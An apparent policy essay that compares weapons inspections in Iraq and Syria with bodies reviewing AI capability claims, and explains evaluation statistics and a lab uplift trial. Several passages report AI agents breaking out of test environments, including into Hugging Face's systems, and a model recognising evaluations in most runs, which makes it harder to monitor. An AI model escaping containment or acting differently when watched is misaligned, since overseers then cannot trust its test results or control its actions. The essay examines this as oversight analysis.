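Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified report alleging that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons and trying to obtain nuclear ones. Fox News' *Highlights of Report on Iraq's Weapons* lists some of the report's evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes. Britain also claimed that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Iraq denied having any banned weapons. Many people found the claims plausible because Iraq had deceived inspectors before.

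Inspections resumed in November 2002. The IAEA investigated the nuclear claims, while a UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

On 27 January 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his staff had carried out 139 inspections at about 106 locations. They had visited every building that satellite images showed to be new or altered since 1998, and found no prohibited nuclear activity. But the first three people the IAEA asked to interview in private had refused (The Independent, *The Baradei Report*). ElBaradei asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News (2003)).

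By 7 March inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. ElBaradei now reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, according to Dawn. The documents behind the claim of an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries.

Blix's reports were less reassuring. In January he said that an Iraqi air force document left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. In February he warned against concluding from such gaps that the weapons existed, but he did not rule out that they did. His inspectors also found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying those missiles under their supervision in March.

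#### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a very fast rotor. Strong aluminium tubes can serve as rotors, so the Security Council had banned Iraq from importing them. Iraq said it wanted the tubes for ordinary artillery rockets. Albright (2003) recounts in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* that President Bush and senior officials nevertheless described them as key centrifuge parts. But centrifuge experts at the US government's own Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets.

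In January, the IAEA initially judged that the tubes fitted Iraq's explanation and would not suit centrifuges without modification. Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts* adds that ElBaradei also said clearly that Iraq had broken the import ban. By March his inspectors had studied documents, interviewed the people involved, and found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The Iraq Inquiry, which later examined Britain's part in the war, quotes him as saying that the records gave "a coherent picture of attempted purchases and intended usage".

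Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the centrifuge claim to the Security Council the same day, after ElBaradei had rejected it (Democracy Now!, 2003). The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

#### What the inspectors knew and what they had not found

By the time of the invasion, the inspectors had disproved some claims outright. For others, they could say only that they had found nothing so far:

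| Subject | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium from Niger | The documents were forgeries | Whether Iraq had sought uranium in another way |
| Aluminium tubes | They fitted the rockets and, as ordered, did not suit centrifuges | Whether anyone in Iraq had a second use in mind |
| Magnets | None that Iraq declared could be used directly in a centrifuge | Whether Iraq had others, or would make them |
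| Nuclear weapons programme | Inspectors found no banned activity in the new or altered buildings they visited | Whether there was any elsewhere |
| Chemical bombs | Iraq's records did not account for about 6,500 | Whether those bombs still existed |
| Missiles | One type exceeded the permitted range | Whether Iraq had undeclared missiles |

Inspectors could disprove only specific claims. When a claim concerned particular tubes or letters, they knew what to examine, and a good explanation of those items was positive evidence against it. They could not rule out hidden weapons in general, because nobody can search every building in a country the size of Iraq.

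Finding nothing was also much stronger evidence against a nuclear programme than against a chemical stockpile. Enriching uranium takes large buildings, specialised imports and hundreds of trained people, whereas someone can bury a few hundred chemical shells in the desert. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the inspections had an 80% chance of finding a revived nuclear programme but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden chemical stockpile. After inspectors found neither, someone who had been 50% sure of each should have been 17% sure of the nuclear programme and 44% sure of the stockpile. By March 2003 the evidence therefore justified serious doubt about the nuclear claim, but not yet confidence that Iraq had no chemical weapons.

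#### The Iraq Survey Group

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, a team of weapons experts who could go anywhere in the occupied country. Its first head, David Kay, had supported the centrifuge claim in September 2002. In October 2003 he reported finding remnants of weapons programmes, including a secret network of laboratories, but no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute.

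His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the Iraq Survey Group's final findings in September 2004 as the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD*. He concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. He also found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The IAEA's findings had therefore been correct, and the governments that dismissed them had endorsed a false alarm.

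Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to end the UN sanctions while preserving Iraq's ability to rebuild its weapons later. Inspectors who look only for weapons could easily miss such an intention, and it is a reason to continue monitoring even after they find none. But the claim that he intended to rebuild weapons is very different from the one governments had made before the war.

Iraq may also have been evasive to hide its weakness from Iran. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering that weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. If his account was true, behaviour that many governments took as a sign of hidden weapons was partly a bluff aimed at Iran.

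Even the Survey Group could not prove that nothing remained, and the Iraq Inquiry notes that Duelfer left open a small possibility that some weapons were still in Iraq. Between 2004 and 2011, American and Iraqi troops came across roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs. These finds show how much a search can miss, even with full access to a country. They did not support the claim that Iraq had been producing new weapons, because they dated from before 1991 and many were badly corroded.

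### "Reasonable grounds": the chemical attack in Douma

Some reviewers have to decide who used a weapon when the accused denies it and will not cooperate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up its Investigation and Identification Team to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that they were responsible. According to the OPCW, international fact-finding bodies consistently use this standard (The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023)). The standard requires less certainty than a criminal conviction, and the team does not express it as a percentage.

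In January 2023 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine onto apartment buildings in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people. In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, the team's head, Oñate (2023), said its investigators had reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data from 70 samples.

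Syria's government, supported by Russia, said that armed groups had staged the attack with Western help to blame the Syrian army. This claim deserved a proper test because those groups had a motive and OPCW inspectors did not reach the sites until two weeks after the attack. Also, according to an internal OPCW engineering assessment that leaked in 2019, it was more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand.

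The team treated staging as one of four possible scenarios and compared each with the evidence. The pattern of chlorine compounds matched gas spreading from the cylinders, and household bleach could not have produced it. Anyone faking the pattern would have had to reproduce the right concentrations in two buildings without knowing where inspectors would later take samples. The stiffness of the bodies meant that the victims had died no more than about 16 hours before rescuers carried them out. The team's weapons experts found that the damage to the cylinders was consistent with a fall from an aircraft but not with placement by hand.

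Oñate also told the Council that the team had found no evidence of anyone staging the attack. That alone would be weak evidence against staging, because competent conspirators would try to leave no trace. The chemical pattern and the damage are much stronger evidence, because they match what the team would expect after a real attack and would be very hard to fake.

Russia also objected on legal grounds, arguing that OPCW members had exceeded their powers when they created the team, so states had no duty to help it. Even if that were correct, it would not make the team's finding false. The team cannot convict anyone or formally rule that Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it leaves those decisions to judges and the OPCW's member states. A standard below criminal proof is reasonable for a finding that others must act on.

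Syria did not answer the team's requests for information, and the team cautiously drew no inference from its silence. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states also refuse. If 90% of guilty states and 10% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal should raise a 50% suspicion to 90%. If 60% of innocent states would refuse, because they distrust the investigators or have other secrets to protect, it should raise the suspicion only to 60%. The IAEA treats a denial of access as itself a possible anomaly, partly because it can prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. The two practices are compatible because a refusal can be a good reason not to clear a state even when it is weak evidence of guilt.

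## The bodies that review AI capability claims

Most bodies that review AI capability claims can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, whereas nuclear inspectors work under agreements that oblige governments to let them in. AI reviewers also usually have no power over what the developer does with the results. The main exception is the European Union, which can demand documents from developers and fine them.

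### The EU's scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They must publish declarations of interest, and they may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

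At least four fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and each of these countries should have at least one member if a qualified candidate applies. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and wanted people who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that build them. The quotas did not keep such people out. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each co-founded an organisation that tests AI models.

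#### What a qualified alert contains

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model on either of two grounds, which Article 90 of the AI Act sets out (ai-act-law.eu has the text). The panel must have reason to suspect that the model:

- poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the whole EU, or
- meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

The second ground mainly concerns classification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes a model meets the conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert on this ground could lead the Commission to impose extra duties on the developer, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

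An alert from the scientific panel must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It does not have to include a probability, a level of severity or a date by which the harm might happen, so it may be impossible to judge afterwards whether the alert was right. The 1976 definition of an earthquake prediction was meant to make that kind of judgement easy. The panel could require the missing details itself, because the regulation lets it add more specific procedures for alerts.

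#### How many members it takes

Members who are worried about a model have three formal options, and each needs a different number of supporters:

| Step | Members needed | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing to gather evidence | 3 | The panel's chair |
| Request for a developer's documents | 20 | The AI Office |
| Qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office |

An alert needs a majority of all the members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 45 members vote, the 31 votes needed are 69% of those cast. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object. That could make a majority much easier to reach, but the regulation does not specify whether the panel can use it for alerts.

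The high bar protects developers from false alarms, and the regulation's stated reason for it is that an alert could have consequences for a company. But it also makes the panel more likely to fail to warn of a real danger. The panel covers everything from cyberattacks to harmful manipulation, so an alert about a biological danger would need votes from many members who don't specialize in biology. Alerts go to the AI Office through a secure system, and the office is only obliged to evaluate them. Since a false alarm would do so little harm at that stage, a lower threshold might work better.

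Limits on access to documents make the problem worse. Only a rapporteur, a panel member whom officials appoint to lead a task, can request documents, and only with the backing of a third of the panel. The AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two other contributors may read what the developer sends. The other 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the strongest evidence for it.

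The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks. It can then request information from the developer, evaluate the model, request changes or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can delay the deadline by asking for more information first. Closing an alert means only that the office decided not to act. The alert may have been wrong, the risk may have been small or the law may not have applied.

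#### What the panel has done so far

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert. Neither its page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, nor its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, mentions one. This is only moderate evidence that the panel has not sent one. The regulation's list of what the panel's secretariat must publish includes the panel's opinions and the conclusions of its hearings, but not alerts. An alert might count as an opinion, but the secretariat can withhold opinions that would reveal confidential business information.

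The panel has influenced an investigation without issuing an alert. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on losses of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve AI. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

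In these cases an alert would have added little, because the companies had already disclosed incidents. The panel's power to send alerts matters more when the AI Office has not noticed a danger.

The office may also lack authority over some of the most important cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and tests before a product goes on sale generally fall outside the Act. If so, the gap is serious, because developers usually discover a dangerous capability before release.

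Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how other people can report problems to the AI Office. Insiders can use an anonymous whistleblowing system. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. Members of the public can use a complaints form, but it doesn't cover the duties of developers of general-purpose models. An outside researcher who finds a dangerous capability therefore fits none of these channels well, and might do better to persuade a member of the panel. If the office finds a violation, it can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

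### International scientific assessments

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It covers only non-military AI. It assesses existing research and has no power to demand a model or its developer's records. But it can choose subjects for short thematic briefs, and according to the United Nations, no UN official reviews or approves its findings.

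The panel presents its annual report to governments at a UN meeting on AI governance. In its first report, in July 2026, it warned that AI was advancing faster than both science and regulation. A yearly report is too slow for evaluating a claim about a new model, because a better model may be out before the next report. The thematic briefs are meant to be faster.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief on 21 September, as an unedited advance version, in time for a gathering of world leaders. The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel distinguishes what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does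 not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that people will stay in control.

That is a sensible way to write about a danger that nobody can yet measure. Parts of the press release are less careful, such as the claim that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". One incident can't support a claim that broad, even alongside other research on agents that pursue goals of their own. Journalists in a hurry are likely to quote that line and leave out the careful distinction.

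The International AI Safety Report is a separate project that began after a summit of governments in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and about 30 countries have nominated advisers. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Like the UN panel, it reviews existing research and does not recommend particular policies.

This report expresses uncertainty mainly in prose, by explaining where researchers disagree and what evidence is missing. The second edition, for example, noted that developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. "Could not rule out" accurately describes an inconclusive test, but it could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with this problem by defining its terms, so "likely"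 means a probability of at least 66%. AI researchers may not have enough evidence to give probabilities for every risk, but governments would learn more from a rough range than from "could not rule out".

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU panel. All three also draw mostly on the same published research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviews would be, though his role in all three does not make any of their findings wrong.

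### Government testers

Government testing institutes can examine models directly, which the international panels cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute gets access through agreements with developers, often before a model's release. It publishes some of its results in detail, such as those from the attacks on its simulated company network. But it cannot block a release, and it does not rate models on a public scale of danger.

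The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can test for capabilities that refusals might hide. Experts from other parts of the government can join the tests.

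By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has published a few, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot tell from the total alone how often CAISI finds a dangerous capability, or how often its findings later prove right.

#### The voluntary framework of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the government can review advanced models up to 30 days before their release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing it after the industry objected.

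Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to create a demanding new one like the UK institute's simulated network. A short review is therefore much better at checking for dangers the testers expected than at discovering new ones.

Outsiders also don't know what the review involves. In August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Information reported in early November that the administration still would not release information about it. When a company launches a model, the public therefore cannot tell whether the government found nothing, found something and accepted it, or never tested the model.

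There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and a detailed biological test might help someone make a weapon. But these reasons do not apply to the rules for deciding what counts as a serious result. The IAEA, for example, publishes its significant quantities but keeps much of what its inspectors see confidential.

A voluntary framework also does not stop the government from using other powers, such as the export controls it used to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

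#### New York's programme

New York State has started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. Governor Kathy Hochul said the stakes were too high to take AI companies at their word. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they will have no access to unreleased models.

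New York's programme could therefore discover a dangerous capability only after many people had access to it. It would still be a useful check on what companies say about released models, particularly if it publishes its methods so that others can repeat the tests. A state law requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027. From then on, they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The researchers will then have more to check, but they still won't have access to the models that CAISI can test.

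### The industry's plans

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to test advanced models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the government oversees it.

As TechCentral describes the plan, technical experts would test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception, under a board with an independent majority. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The rules would apply to advanced models from any country, including those anyone can download, but start-ups and universities would be exempt. Constantin (2026),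 in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

Compulsory testing would give the body a clear status rule, which most AI reviewers lack. But a "pass" could easily mislead people, because a developer might present it as proof of safety.

The plan won support from the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Others objected to the industry's role. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, argued that international standards bodies had worked because countries faced real penalties for ignoring them, so a body that relied on voluntary compliance would produce only suggestions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The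 Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The exemption for start-ups partly answers Gomez's objection, but a growing company would eventually lose it, and its larger rivals might have helped decide when. The plan also has no way to make Chinese developers submit their models. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

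#### From a supervised body to an unsupervised one

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on the idea of a standards body. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the companies wanted to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft order to create it did not win enough support within the administration. Reports suggest that the authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce the standards.

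This plan leaves out much of what makes FINRA effective. Most American brokerage firms must join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule it. A developer could presumably leave the AI authority after a bad result, and no public official could step in if the authority were too lenient. The authority could still be useful, since common standards would make companies' tests easier to compare. But outsiders would have less reason to trust its verdicts than those of the body Hassabis first described.

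Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. Such an agency could demand access, and a developer could not avoid it by leaving. But it would depend on the government of the day, which might favour some companies or punish others. A law could limit that danger by requiring the agency to publish its criteria and allowing companies to appeal. The White House has shown little interest. Its former AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

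#### Auditors under the White House accord

President Trump instead reached a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
2. a team inside the company that checks those controls
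3. an independent external auditor
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump described it as morally binding. On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to "aim to" have the board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor who started on the last permitted day would have a month to examine a company's controls before that review, which is very little time for a first audit.

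The auditor mainly checks whether a company's controls work, rather than testing what its models can do. A company with good controls could still underestimate a model. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board. As news outlets describe them, neither the accord nor the December statement commits companies to publishing those reports.

A proposal from January 2026 would make such audits much more informative. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage, who now belongs to the EU panel, and his co-authors call for outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to unpublished company information. They suggest four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how thoroughly someone has checked a claim, not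 how dangerous the model is. If companies had to publish the level along with the result, readers could tell a quick review from a deep one.

### No public register of claims

None of these bodies appears to keep a public register of individual AI capability claims with dated changes in their status. The EU's alert system comes closest. Its users must be able to withdraw, correct, modify and close an alert, so the AI Office could easily keep a dated history of each one. However, it has no clear duty to publish that history. The testing institutes publish reports on particular models, but readers have to work out whether a later report supersedes an earlier one.

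A useful entry in a register of capability claims could be short. It would include the claim, who made it, its current status, the main evidence, and the date of the next review, and it could leave out dangerous technical details. Without such a register, nobody can easily calculate how often a reviewer's warnings and reassurances turn out to be right.

| Body | What starts a review | Access | What it publishes | Status words | What can follow |
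|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Its own members, the AI Office or national authorities | Developers' documents, if the AI Office agrees | Opinions and hearing conclusions; no clear duty to publish alerts | Alerts can be withdrawn, corrected, modified or closed | The AI Office can request information, evaluate the model or request changes |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly cycle, or the panel's own choice | Existing research and outside experts | Annual reports and thematic briefs | No fixed scale | Governments discuss the findings |
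| International AI Safety Report | A regular publication cycle | Existing research | Full reports | No fixed scale; uncertainty in prose | Governments may use the findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with a developer | Models, often before release | Results for some models | No fixed scale; describes successes as a minimum | The developer or government may respond |
| CAISI (United States) | Agreement with a developer | Models, often with fewer safeguards | A few evaluations | No public scale | The government may respond |
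| US voluntary framework | A developer shares a model | Up to 30 days before release | The White House has refused to publish the framework | Unknown | Unknown |
| New York's programme | The state's researchers | Only what companies disclose publicly | Evidence for state officials | None announced | State officials may respond |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Enforcement powers not yet settled |
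| Auditors under the White House accord | The company hires them, by 31 December 2026 | The company's controls | No known commitment to publish | None announced | The board committee oversees repairs |

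## How an AI capability claim is tested

An evaluator can test a claim that an AI model is dangerous only after specifying who would use the model, for what task, with what equipment, and how often they would succeed. The 1976 earthquake panel similarly required a magnitude, an area and a time.

Companies' own definitions supply only some of the details. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a threshold called CB-1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the new model and its tests, explains that a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The definition specifies the user's background and the task, but not the user's time, money and equipment, or how much help is "meaningful".

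A testable version of the claim might be that 20% of science undergraduates with the model would complete a specified task in an equipped laboratory within eight weeks, compared with 10% of those with only the internet. An experiment could show this is wrong.

### From the claim to a published result

Once the claim is precise, the evaluator has five more things to do:

1. Choose a proxy, which is a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. It may be a written exam, a simulated computer network or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.
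2. Draw out the best performance the model can give. Evaluators call this elicitation, and they do it with prompts, tools, extra computing time and sometimes further training.
3. Score the results by a rule written in advance. The scorers should not know which results came from people with AI help.
4. Compare the score with a capability threshold.
5. Publish the result with the model's version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts and the failures.

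The result can depend heavily on how testers elicit a model's capabilities. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of cyber skills that limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the limit made models easier to compare but caused the results to understate what they could do. AISI had used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and the newest models benefited most from a higher limit.

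Third-party evaluators often have to work quickly. The research organisation METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to test how much the model might speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these conditions and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Readers of a system card could easily miss this caveat and assume that an outside evaluator had confirmed the company's decision.

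### What successes and failures show

One genuine success proves that a model has a capability in the test setting. In AISI's May tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke through a simulated network called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, but the rate is above zero. The evaluator only has to check that the success was real, because a leaked answer or a scoring flaw can produce a false one.

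A failed test shows only that the model did not display the capability under that elicitation. No model had solved Cooling Tower until about a month after Anthropic launched the first version of Mythos Preview, so the earlier failures did not prove that AI could not solve it.

Repeated failures do put an upper limit on the success rate, under certain assumptions. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

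(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The approximation is poor for ten attempts and very good for a hundred:

| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After 50 failures, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 6%. This holds only if:

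- every attempt has the same chance of success
- the attempts are independent
- the scoring recognises every success
- the model makes a full effort, with the tools, time and help that a real user would have

Evaluators often break the second condition. Suppose the 50 attempts are five tries at each of ten tasks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26%.

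Even a sound upper limit of 6% on the success rate may not be very reassuring. An attacker with a 5.8% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Whether this matters depends on the resources each attempt takes and whether anyone notices the failures.

The last condition is the hardest to check. More attempts cannot make up for poor elicitation, just as inspectors cannot find plutonium kept in another building by opening more containers in this one.

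### An uplift trial in a real laboratory

Many dangers depend on what people can do with an AI system's help. Uplift is how much better they do a task with the system than without it. The most reliable way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without the system.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. It ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

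Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were less likely to hide an effect.

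The trial had strong protections against bias. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Two funders had seats on the advisory board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the funders had no authority over the design.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Very few people in either group managed it:

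| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows no sign of uplift, but its interval includes both a large reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling. Each P-value is the chance of seeing a gap in favour of AI at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. The result for regular attenders looks stronger, but it excludes 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. The second row is more reliable because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

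The last row comes from a statistical model that combined all five tasks. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within the credible interval. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks. The result suggests that AI probably helped somewhat and was unlikely to have multiplied success by more than 2.6.

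Participants with AI also had higher completion rates than those without it on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than the same result across 22 independent steps, because someone who starts well tends to be ahead at several later steps too. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

#### Why the trial could not settle the question

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, it would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against the possibility that AI doubles the number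 of novices who succeed.

The way participants used AI may also have limited their results. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. However, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result much.

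The trial provides little evidence about the models of December 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to them only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. All of these models are now more than 15 months old. Newer ones can work longer on their own and make fewer mistakes, and many more people know how to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

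The trial showed that a high score on a written biology test can overstate how much a model helps someone doing laboratory work. Finding out whether the gap is still as wide would require another trial with current models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

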